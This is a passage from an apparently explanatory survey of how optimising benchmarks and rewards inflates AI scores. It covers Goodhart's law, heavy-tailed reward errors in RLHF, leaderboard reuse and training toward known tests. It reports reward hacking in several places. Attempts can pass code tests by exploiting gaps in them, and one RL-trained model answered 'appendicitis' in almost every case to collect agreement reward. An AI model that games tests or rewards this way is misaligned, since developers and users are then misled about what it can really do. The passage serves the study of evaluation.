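| 4 | 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 |

A noisier test produces a higher winning score but a winner with a lower true value. Someone who could see the true values would pick a candidate with a true value of 2.5 from the 100. Selecting by score still helps, because the winner's true value keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, and the highest scorer remains the best bet. The harm in this case is that the score overstates the winner's true value.

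*Embedded Agency* says this variant seems the easiest to beat, since an evaluator can shrink each score by the factor above, but that requires knowing the error variance. Evaluators can estimate the part of the error that comes from having a limited number of test items. *SOTA or Luck?* calculates that halving the expected inflation in the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks, under an approximation that sorts models into tiers. Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't reduce the rest of the error, such as points that a model gains or loses for the layout of its answers.

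### When the error has heavy tails

The reassuring part of that result depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Suppose a candidate scores about 10. Two possible explanations are that the error alone exceeds 10, or that the true value and the error both exceed 5. If both have a standard normal distribution, the second is about ten billion times likelier. If the true value stays normal but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ (for x above 1), the error alone exceeds 10 in one case in a thousand, while both exceed 5 in about two cases in a billion. Nearly all candidates with very high scores then have very large errors and ordinary true values.

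El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how well the measure tracks the goal among the top-scoring candidates. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation falls toward zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. If the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the expected value of the goal rises to a plateau. Further selection then neither helps nor harms, which they call a weak Goodhart's law.

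With a power-law error, whose extreme values are much more common, the expected goal value first rises and then falls back to what it would have been without selection. They call this the strong law. Among the top candidates, the correlation between measure and goal turns negative because a candidate with a low goal value needs a larger error to pass the threshold. Under a power law, an error that has to be large tends to overshoot by more, so the candidates furthest above the threshold are more often those with low goal values.

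They derive a rough limit on safe selection for such cases. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. The overall correlation between the measure and the goal is 1/√(1 + ε²), and selecting a fraction of candidates smaller than about ε may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49%. With 0.99, it is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

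These figures do not apply to every measure. With normally distributed errors, selection can be much stronger before it does harm. If the goal has a thicker tail than the error, the measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal at the highest scores. In one example, where both followed power laws and the error had the thicker tail, harm began only when selecting about the top one in four million. But in practice, a correlation across ordinary models gives little information about the tails.

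*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As in the RLVR formula, they usually subtract a KL penalty for drifting from the original model, which they hope will keep the language model's answers within the range where the reward model is accurate.

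Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope can fail. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the reward is heavy-tailed, the language model can produce answers with reward above some huge t with probability c/t. Those answers alone add at least c to the average reward, because c/t × t = c. The KL is at most about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. With p = 1/t³, c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the average reward rises by more than 10 and the KL is only about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, such as p = e⁻ᵗ, the same formula gives a KL near c however large t is.

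If true value is light-tailed, a model this close to the original can't be much better. It can therefore earn unlimited reward with no real improvement, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the expected true value without limit.

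They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards, but the strings they found were extremely improbable and gave only small gains. Producing the best such string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. This is reasonable evidence against the catastrophic case for those models, although a better search might have found worse strings.

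Light tails alone are not enough, because errors in practice probably depend on true value. Other researchers have measured true quality falling as a model optimises a learned reward, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this dependence is the reason. They describe a case in which only mediocre candidates, those with V between −1 and 1, are scored with random error, which averages zero at every true value. All other candidates get exact scores. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre candidate with a lucky error, because such errors are much more common than extremely good candidates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) has since formalised Goodhart's law without assuming that error and true value are independent.

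A program that awards either 10 or 0, as in RLVR, cannot produce unlimited rewards, which rules out this form of the catastrophic result. Selection can still favour errors. If one attempt in a thousand passes a set of code tests by exploiting a gap in them, and one in a million passes by solving the problem, training on the passing attempts will mostly reinforce the exploit.

### When one reward function cannot be hacked

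If no measure is perfect, a developer might at least want one that never ranks a worse system above a better one. Skalse and colleagues asked when this is possible. They work with policies, which are rules giving the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the actions are the possible next words. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of policy π and J₂(π) its expected reward on the proxy (the reward that training uses). The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

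J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and no change that improves the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house. The true reward is 1 point each for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally is unhackable, as long as cleaning each room is all-or-nothing.

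That safety disappears if the robot can clean each room with any probability. Cleaning the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6 each has a proxy value and a true value of 1.2. Always cleaning the attic and kitchen has a proxy value of only 1 but a true value of 2.

Their main theorem generalises this. In any finite environment, if the set of available policies contains an open set, meaning some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities, then two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. In any other case, some small change to these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and an open set always contains two policies that differ by such a change.

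Considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy does not help, because that set also contains an open set. The result changes if the set of policies is finite. Every true reward function then has some proxy that is unhackable, informative and not equivalent to it, as long as at least two policies behave differently.

The set of policies a language model can represent may not contain an open set, as the theorem assumes, because a network with a fixed number of weights cannot adjust its probabilities independently in every possible context. Skalse and colleagues only partly settle such cases. For a finite set of policies, such as ten finished models that a laboratory is choosing between, a safe proxy exists. However, the theorem gives no reason to think that the laboratory's favourite benchmark is one.

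"Hackable" also means only that a bad pair of policies exists. Skalse and colleagues stress that training may never reach that pair, and call their own definition arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding definition, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a proxy ends up with lower true reward than the policy the developer started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove a guarantee for a method of correcting reward functions. The definition is closer to what a developer wants to know, but checking whether a policy meets it still requires some way of measuring the true reward.

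### Testing against the same held-out set many times

Even a test that measures exactly the right thing can lose accuracy through repeated use. Suppose a test has n items drawn at random from some source, and developers fix k models before seeing any results. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard bound on the probability that any of the k scores differs from its true value by more than ε:

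2k · exp(−2ε²n).

The typical worst error among k models tested on n items grows very slowly with k, like √(log k / n). With 10,000 items and 95% confidence, the bound allows an error of 1.4 percentage points for one model and 2.3 points for the worst of a thousand.

The calculation fails once developers use earlier scores to design later models. The models then depend on the particular test items, so their scores are biased. The worst-case error for such adaptive testing grows like √(k/n).

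A participant can exploit this without reading the questions. On a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the participant submits 1,000 sheets of random answers, keeps the roughly 500 that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each of these sheets agrees with the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined sheet should score about 57%, but the participant's expected score on new questions is still 50%.

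Competition organisers usually respond by limiting how often people can submit and rounding the scores. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, also keeps part of the test data for a final private ranking. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a more general remedy, in which analysts can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm that controls what it reveals. But according to *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), under standard assumptions about what computers can compute, no efficient method can keep the answers even mildly valid for more than about n² adaptive queries, where n is the number of held-out data points.

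Blum and Hardt avoid the limit by asking for less. A leaderboard does not need an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. Their Ladder mechanism works as follows:

1. Compare the new submission's score with the best score already released.
2. If it is better by more than a fixed margin, release the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, release the old best score again.

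In the yes-or-no example, nearly all the random sheets would score between 49% and 51%. With a margin of 2 points, the participant would see the same number almost every time, so could not tell which sheets to keep.

The proof relies on the Ladder releasing little information. With a margin of 0.02, the released score can improve at most about 50 times, however many submissions there are. This limits the number of possible feedback histories, and so the number of models that participants could have built in response. Blum and Hardt can then apply the bound for fixed models to all of them at once. The resulting error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and no method can do better than order (log k / n)^(1/2). Suppose n = 10,000 and the number of submissions rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Ignoring constants, √(k/n) increases from 0.32 to 1, an error too large to be useful, while the Ladder's error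 bound increases only from about 0.117 to 0.123.

On submissions from a real Kaggle contest, the Ladder's ranking was very close to Kaggle's own, with no statistically significant differences. That contest had little overfitting to correct, so the result mainly shows that the mechanism does no harm. The guarantee weakens if participants can use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

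Overfitting from reuse has been milder in practice than the worst case. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that newer models that did better on an old test set also did better on a new one, and proposes that the similarity between models helps explain this. The Ladder also does not address training on the test task. A model trained on thousands of similar questions will do better on new items too, and the Ladder will correctly report the improvement.

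### Developers who compete on a leaderboard

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper for ICML 2026, model that kind of training as a game. A benchmark designer moves first and chooses an amount of tuning, Δ, to give every submitted model on data for the benchmark. Ordinary leaderboards have Δ = 0. The developers then simultaneously decide how much extra effort e to spend on the benchmark. A model with underlying ability θ scores v(θ, Δ + e), and its developer's payoff is

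R(rank) − c(e),

the reward for its place in the ranking minus the cost of the effort. The designer wants the ranking to match underlying ability at the lowest tuning cost. Developers know one another's abilities, but the designer does not.

The results assume that more able models score higher for the same effort, that effort has diminishing returns, and that scores level off. They also assume that the extra effort a weaker model needs to reach a target score does not shrink as the target rises, and that each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before.

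In a Nash equilibrium, no developer can gain by changing its own effort while the others keep theirs. Chen and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, the models must be ranked by ability. The developer in last place then has no reason to make any extra effort, because it cannot fall further. The next one up can then also stop without losing its place, and so on to the top. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody makes any extra effort.

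That outcome is often unstable. Suppose first place is worth 10 units of effort and second place nothing, and the weaker developer can overtake with 1 unit. If neither is making an effort, the weaker one will overtake. The stronger developer then makes enough effort to regain the lead, and each raises its effort in turn until overtaking again would take the weaker one more than 10 units. At that point the weaker developer does best to make no effort. The stronger one can then cut its own effort, and the contest begins again.

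No equilibrium exists if, for any two neighbouring places in the ranking, the difference in reward exceeds the effort needed to overtake. The theorem depends on this condition and covers only strategies without randomisation, although the paper's abstract describes the lack of an equilibrium as a fact about current benchmarks. The condition is most plausible when scores are close together, as they are on benchmarks that nearly all leading models pass or nearly all fail.

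*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) gets a similar result from a two-developer game in which the chance of winning rises smoothly with the lead. In its example, investment costs α per unit and τ describes how sharply the evaluator separates the developers. If τ > 4α, the game has an equilibrium only when developers randomise. If τ ≤ 4α, the same calculation shows that neither developer gains by investing. An evaluator who treated small differences as near-ties would therefore weaken the incentive to invest.

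Chen and colleagues' remedy is to tune every model before the test. Because effort has diminishing returns, the models' scores are then on the flatter part of the curve, where overtaking takes much more work. Once Δ is large enough that overtaking brings no net gain for any neighbouring pair, making no extra effort is an equilibrium. It is the only one, since no other candidate existed, and it ranks the models correctly.

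One estimate of the size of this effect used five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without common tuning, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each would be enough to change a rank. After 3,000 steps of common tuning, it would take at least 384,668. The larger number is extrapolated from curves fitted to runs of 3,000 steps, so its exact value means little, but the increase is clear from the curves themselves. Separate experiments have tested whether such tuning makes rankings more consistent in practice.

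Many of the assumptions don't hold in practice. Laboratories don't know their rivals' abilities exactly, scores are noisy, and the contest continues over many releases. A laboratory may have spent heavily on test-like data long before the designer's tuning, whereas the Qwen experiment assumes that the models start with roughly equal preparation. The game also assumes that benchmark effort has no value beyond the score, though training on bug reports may make a model better at repairing software for its users. And the designer needs permission to fine-tune every model, but a laboratory that keeps its weights private may refuse.

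Chen and colleagues acknowledge that common tuning blurs the line between what a model can already do and how well it adapts. Tuning makes the benchmark a target for every model to a similar degree. This can make comparisons fairer, but it does not show what any of the models could have done without preparation.

### When findings return to training

Evaluation after training avoids these problems when an outside team tests the finished model on tasks that the laboratory did not know about. Nobody has chosen or trained the model for its error on those tasks, so selection has not inflated the score. The laboratory has also made no adaptive queries to the test, and it cannot tune for a test that it cannot predict. The test may still cover too little or reward the wrong thing, but optimisation has not made those faults worse.

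The condition no longer holds once the laboratory uses the results in training or in choosing a version to release, because the tasks have then become target measures. For example, investigators might find that a model gives dangerous help with hacking, and the laboratory might retrain it until it passes the same test. Some versions that pass will have lost the ability, while others will only have stopped showing it on those questions. The old test cannot distinguish them, so the investigators need new tasks that were not used in the retraining.

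Investigators can also introduce selection themselves. A team that tries 100 unrelated tasks and reports only the most impressive result picks the highest of 100 scores. If errors vary as much as true performance does, about half of that result is error on average, even though no developer optimised anything. The team can correct for this by retesting the apparent ability on new items.

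## Experiments on training toward known tests

Mathematical results show how optimising a measure can inflate it, but not how much real models' scores have been inflated. Researchers can estimate this by giving many finished models the same preparation for a test and comparing their scores again. They can also train models from scratch, some aimed at a particular test and some not.

### Newer and older models after the same preparation

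Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of world knowledge. Base models have been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned to chat or follow instructions, and these ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports from about that time began to describe practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining.

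Newer models often train with more computing power, so a plain comparison with older ones would be unfair. The team therefore estimated each model's pretraining compute, C, as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. They then fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε,

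where A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing and ε is noise. Models whose log C is below cₑ only guess, and α sets how fast accuracy rises above that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute.

That advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same material and tested it again. The material for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. Afterwards, the advantage was small and not statistically significant on either test. Some older models went from random guessing to a respectable score. Older models gained far more than newer ones, apparently because the newer models had already received much of this training.

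To check whether the fine-tuning settings happened to suit the older models, the team gave only the newer models whichever learning rate produced their best MMLU score. The newer models' estimated advantage moved from about −0.5 points to +0.5, which is still negligible.

The split by date only approximates how much task training each model had, so the team also varied that training directly. It took only the older models, fine-tuned a copy of each on the task data, and compared the copies with the originals. The copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than newer models had outperformed older ones. After the team fine-tuned both groups further, the gap disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the comparison by date because the copies and originals differed only in their task training.

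Equal preparation also changed the rankings. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one moved 21 places. Before this preparation, the Qwen 1.5 family looked better than Llama 2 at any given level of compute, and all the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, the three families had nearly the same scores at a given level of compute. The improvement since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size. Newer models could still be better value, since Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which used a similar amount of pretraining compute and costs much more to run.

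The GSM8K result is harder to interpret than the MMLU result, because a model fine-tuned on 600,000 mathematics problems may learn mathematics as well as the style of the test. The older models may have caught up because fine-tuning taught them what the newer ones had learned in pretraining. In that case, the newer models' 19-point lead reflected a real difference in ability at release, but it was not evidence of a better way to pretrain.

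### Practice, leaked answers and emergence

Contamination could also have given newer models an advantage, since nearly all the models came out after MMLU and GSM8K were public. To separate contamination from practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two more tests. ARC Challenge contains school science questions (it is unrelated to Chollet's puzzles), and HellaSwag tests common sense. Evaluators usually score both by the "cloze" method. They show the model only the question, calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four options as a continuation, and take the most probable as its answer. In MMLU's usual format, the model sees all four options and has to pick one.

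With cloze scoring, newer models had no significant advantage on either test. When the team rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, newer models led by roughly as much as they did on MMLU. Fine-tuning all the models on the multiple-choice data removed that lead. Newer models also lost their advantage on MMLU when the team scored it by the cloze method.

The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions, without necessarily knowing more. Leaked MMLU answers would not explain why rewriting a different test gives these models the same lead. In Messick's terms, MMLU scores contained construct-irrelevant variance, and training had increased it. Some contamination may still have occurred, because a model that had memorised the letters of MMLU's answers would also lose its advantage under cloze scoring. There is no similar evidence for GSM8K, which does not use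 multiple choice.

The team then tested whether practice affects emergence. Among the older models, accuracy on MMLU stayed near chance until about 10²² FLOPs, roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B, and then climbed. As the team fine-tuned the models on more multiple-choice questions, accuracy began to climb at lower compute. After 64,000 examples, the climb began at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly the compute of Pythia 410M and about a seventeenth of the original threshold. A straight line relating accuracy to log compute explained 63% of the variation between models before fine-tuning and 95% after. Results on GSM8K were similar.

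Part of the apparent threshold for knowledge was therefore a threshold for handling the multiple-choice format. Changing the metric did not have the same effect. Some researchers attribute emergence to all-or-nothing scoring, but the jump on MMLU remained under the Brier score, which gives credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer.

This result favours specifying a capability early. A developer who trains broadly and tests only at the end may be surprised by an ability that they could have found by fine-tuning a much smaller model on a specified task. However, the method needs training data related to the task, so it cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought to specify.

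The 56 models date from 2021 to mid-2024, and by the same formula none used more than about 10²⁴ FLOPs. The team found similar patterns in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models and on five other benchmarks, including the harder MMLU Pro and GPQA, so the effect is unlikely to be limited to two old tests. These results do not show how large the effect is for the leading models of 2026, whose developers disclose less about training and rarely let outsiders fine-tune them freely.

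### Choosing pretraining data to match benchmarks

Researchers at Apple tested the effect of targeting by training models from the start, in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). Developers commonly filter web text for "quality" before pretraining, and they judge a filter by how well models trained on its output do on benchmarks. The researchers argue that any such filter already has a target, even if nobody has stated it. They made the target explicit with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which has three steps:

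1. Represent each benchmark example and each of 10 million sampled web documents as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have similar lists.
2. For each benchmark example, rank the sampled documents by similarity. Give each document a score based on its best rank for any example, so that a close match to one question is enough.
3. Train a simple classifier to recognise the top tenth of the sample, apply it to the whole collection of web text, and pretrain on the highest-scoring tenth.

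BETR does not add benchmark questions to the training data, and even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to those questions. The benchmarks are still target measures, because their content determines which documents the model is trained on.

The researchers used BETR in two ways. In the "evaluation-aware" version, they selected text to match ten standard tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and the trivia test TriviaQA, and then evaluated the models on those same tests, which they called Core. In the "evaluation-blind" version, they selected text to match 39 other benchmarks, called Noncore, and did not use Core scores to adjust the method. For comparison, they also trained models on unfiltered text and on text from existing filters. One of these filters, DCLM-Baseline, favours documents that resemble instruction data and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

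The researchers trained more than 500 models, with 53 for each dataset, and fitted curves relating compute to Core accuracy. Evaluation-aware selection reached the same accuracy as DCLM-Baseline with 1.8 times less compute on one collection of web text and 2.5 times less on another. It used 2.8 times less compute than the second collection's own high-quality filter, and 4.7 times less than no filtering on both collections. The reduction in compute varied widely between tests. On the second collection, it was a factor of 10.4 for ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, but only 1.8 for WinoGrande.

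The researchers then trained larger models, with 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and tested them on both suites. These are the average scores for the first collection of text:

| Method for choosing training text | Core (10 tests) | Noncore (39 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| BETR aimed at Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model aimed at Core scored highest of the three on Core and lowest on Noncore. Core covers world knowledge, common sense and language understanding, so someone who saw only the Core average could reasonably have taken it as a sign of general ability and chosen that model for other work. The researchers describe this as an example of Goodhart's law.

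The exact size of the gap on Noncore is uncertain. The model that scored 46.4 was trained on text the researchers chose to match those 39 benchmarks, and they held out no test questions. The benchmarks may also have influenced DCLM-Baseline somewhat, since they come from the evaluation suite of the project that developed it. The researchers did not repeat the large runs to measure random variation, but the reversal appeared on both collections of text, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

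The best evidence of generalisation comes from the evaluation-blind model, which scored 65.0 on Core, a held-out measure for that model. This was about the same as DCLM-Baseline and better than the 63.3 scored by the model trained on unfiltered text, so targeting helped on tests outside the target set. But the researchers had still specified 39 benchmarks before training, so the result is stronger evidence for targeting many tests than for targeting none.

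In smaller runs, Core performance stayed roughly flat as the researchers went from one Noncore target to five, then improved as they added more. The subject matter of the targets also affected Core performance. Choosing text to resemble GitHub code lowered the Core average from 56.0 to 52.3, while choosing it to resemble a set of mathematics problems raised it to 60.4, almost as high as the 60.9 from targeting all the Noncore benchmarks.

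Models aimed at a single test became specialists. The one aimed at WinoGrande scored 72.2 on it, the highest of any model, but 27.7 on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25 and the model aimed at MMLU scored 53.0. Averaged over the ten Core tests, the specialists scored between 52.1 and 58.7, compared with 62.3 for a model aimed at all ten together. Scores on related tests rose together; for example, the model aimed at ARC-Easy also did well on other science and knowledge questions.

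Leaked test items explain little of this. Matching documents to the benchmarks' test questions instead of their training questions changed the Core average by 0.1 points, and removing web text that overlapped with the tests lowered it by 0.2 points. Both checks used the first collection. The researchers did not try to remove leaked questions from the second, where they are harder to find by matching words because some of the text was rephrased by a language model.

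Scale limits how far these results apply. The largest runs used about 6 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly a twelfth of the pretraining compute of Llama 3 8B. All the text was in English, with no dedicated code data, and the researchers did not check whether the gains survived fine-tuning.

Larger models also did better with less selective filtering. The researchers fitted the best percentage of text to keep as 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25, where C is training compute in FLOPs. This gives 4% at 10²⁰ FLOPs and about 22% at 10²³. If the formula continued to hold, developers would do best to keep all the text at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Nobody tested it near that scale, and the researchers warn that a different curve may fit better there. The trend was also much weaker when they trained a model of fixed size for longer. Still, it suggests that the loss of breadth from choosing pretraining text this way may shrink as models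 grow, although developers can still aim at tests in later stages of training.

### Comparing models by what they can learn

A developer choosing a model to build on may care less about its current scores than about how well it will do after further training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, call this the model's "potential". They measured it for 61 models on 24 benchmarks by fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's training data before testing it. Chen and colleagues proposed the same kind of common tuning to discourage leaderboard competition.

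The team used up to 50,000 training examples per benchmark and kept the version of each model that scored best on separate validation questions. It then compared the model rankings from different benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks on average put about 76% of model pairs in the same order without fine-tuning and 88% with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

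Fine-tuning could have made the rankings agree by introducing a shared distortion. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which was newer than any of the models. For base models, rankings by this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards (τ = 0.78), so fine-tuning seems to bring out differences that already existed. The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51), whose earlier training tends to raise benchmark scores while making them worse at predicting ordinary text.

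Differences in model size probably explain some of the agreement. The models ranged from 124 million parameters or fewer to 14 billion, and almost any sensible test will rank the largest above the smallest. Someone choosing between two 7-billion-parameter models needs the tests to agree on much smaller differences. The team also excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Of the 24 it kept, only two required models to write their own answers.

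The greater agreement weakens construct validity. After fine-tuning, benchmarks of language understanding agreed with question-answering benchmarks (0.76) as closely as they agreed with one another (0.75). A single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70% before tuning, and that factor rose with pretraining compute. Kearns's example of mathematics tests whose scores track those on a geography quiz illustrates the same problem. After tuning, a ranking on a mathematics test is good evidence of which model is the better starting point in general, but weak evidence of distinctly mathematical ability.

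This method also needs suitable training data, and the result depends on the evaluator's choice. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the training dataset.

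Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question to learn the expected form of answer. It then answers each benchmark question 32 times. The training program treats the most common answer to each question as correct and rewards the attempts that match it. Changing the starting question altered the MATH500 score by less than one point.

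In this second stage, the model trains on a benchmark's own questions, which would normally count as contamination even though it never sees the answers. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half of MATH500 and testing on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same.

Rewarding agreement can also teach a model to give the same answer regardless of the case. On a benchmark of medical diagnosis, Wang and Heckel skipped the practice question for one model, which then learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases. Its answers almost always agreed, so they earned nearly the full reward, but its accuracy was 25%. Including the single practice question prevented this reward hacking.

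With both stages in place, Wang and Heckel compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math, with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points in published results, but the lead nearly disappeared when all the models received the new training. For a small Llama model, the gap on MATH500 fell from 49.4 points to about 5.8, mostly because the base model's score rose from 0.6% to 40.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's outputs, was an exception and kept its advantage.

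Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. The rise from 0.6% to 40.5% supports this conclusion, since a model is unlikely to learn that much mathematics from one worked problem and its own guesses. But the second stage is reinforcement learning on mathematics, so it may have given the base model the same improvement that the other versions had gained earlier. In that case, the reported gains were real but easy to reproduce. The published scores also came from other teams' set-ups, and Wang and Heckel limited answers to about 3,000 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models trained to reason at length.

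### Potential or performance as released

The two measures differed widely on the medical benchmark. As released, Gemma-3-1B diagnosed 21.9% of cases correctly, which was worse than guessing. After Wang and Heckel's training, it diagnosed 42.3% correctly. MedGemma, a larger medical model, went from 69.4% to 86%, and two Qwen3 models reached about the accuracy of human doctors. The models received all the relevant information at once, whereas a doctor usually has to decide which tests to order.

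Reporting only the higher figure, and not the 21.9%, would mislead a clinic that planned to use Gemma unchanged. The score after training is more relevant to a company that intends to train a model on its own cases. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both, which seems right as long as evaluators also say how much training they gave. Potential depends on that amount. A model that reaches 80% after one practice question is different from one that needs 600,000, so Chollet's objection to measuring skill alone applies here too.

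Running time also affects the choice. Wang and Heckel took 19 minutes to test a 0.6-billion-parameter model directly on GSM8K. Their method took 6.6 times as long, and ordinary fine-tuning took 32 times as long. Their method also does not suit programming tasks, where a majority vote is unreliable because two correct programs may look entirely different.

Neither a model's score as released nor its score after equal tuning shows how far the developer's training has generalised. The developer may have trained the released model heavily for that test, and equal tuning corrects for this by training every model heavily for it. To measure generalisation, an evaluator needs tests that were kept out of training altogether.

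### Suites that pair known and unseen tests

A laboratory can plan for overfitting to its target tests by choosing held-out tests at the same time. In Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues included every skill in both a development suite and an unseen suite, except safety, which had no unseen test. Because scores on the unseen suite played no part in development, the team could use them to detect overfitting from its choices of data mixture, algorithm and settings, as well as from the training examples. It had no comparable check on whether good safety results extended beyond the tests it had used.

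An unseen suite keeps this value only until its results influence another round of training. The two suites are also harder to compare when they differ in difficulty, as IFEval and IFEval-OOD did. The BETR experiments mostly avoided this problem by comparing models with different targets on the same tests, so a test's difficulty affected every model.

Even then, the team cannot tell from a change in the unseen score which part of the training caused it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *GDPevo* by stating the link between the training and test tasks when they built the tasks. Their benchmark is for AI agents, models that can use software tools over many steps. It has 24 groups of business tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and law. Each group has five training tasks and five test tasks, all set in the same simulated company.

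Every company follows invented rules that a model could not know from pretraining. One rule might set which sponsors take priority, and another might exclude customers on a blacklist. The designers spread these rules across the training tasks and recombine them in the test tasks. For example, a test task may need both the priority rule and the blacklist rule when no training task used them together. A table records which rules each task uses, so if an agent fails, an evaluator can see which rule it missed and which training tasks used that rule.

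The agents in these experiments worked through the training tasks and wrote instructions that a fresh copy of the agent read before the test. Their weights did not change. With the training answers available, an agent using GPT-5.5 improved from 49.4% to 64.5%, and one using Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 50.6% to 67.1%. An agent using a DeepSeek model gained only about 5 points. A model given all the rules scored 91.6%, so even the best agents were missing many rules or applying them wrongly.

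Part of the average gain follows from how Zhou, Liu and colleagues chose their tasks. They kept a group of tasks only if a trial agent scored roughly 40–60% without training and improved by about 10 to 30 points after studying the training answers. Because the trial agent used GPT-5.5, that model's 15-point gain was close to guaranteed. Differences between agents and between types of feedback are more informative, because the selection did not fix them.

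The type of feedback affected how well learning transferred to other tasks. In a small test, agents studied one group of tasks and then attempted a group from another business area. When they learned from the correct answers, performance fell in five of the six combinations, by up to 5 points. When they made their own attempts and saw only their scores, performance rose in three of the six, by up to 6.5 points, and never fell by more than 1 point. The test used only one group from each of three areas, so the pattern may not hold more widely. But the agents that saw the answers improved the most on test tasks from the group they had studied, so testing them only on that group would have missed the declines in other areas.

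## Experiments on what targeted training changes elsewhere

Training a model toward one measure also changes what it does on tasks outside that measure. For example, the BETR model targeted at the Core tests had the lowest average on the Noncore tests. Developers can see such changes only with a second measure that the training does not use. When they train on human feedback, the natural second measure is people's judgement, but collecting it at every stage of training is expensive.

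### When the reward keeps rising and quality falls

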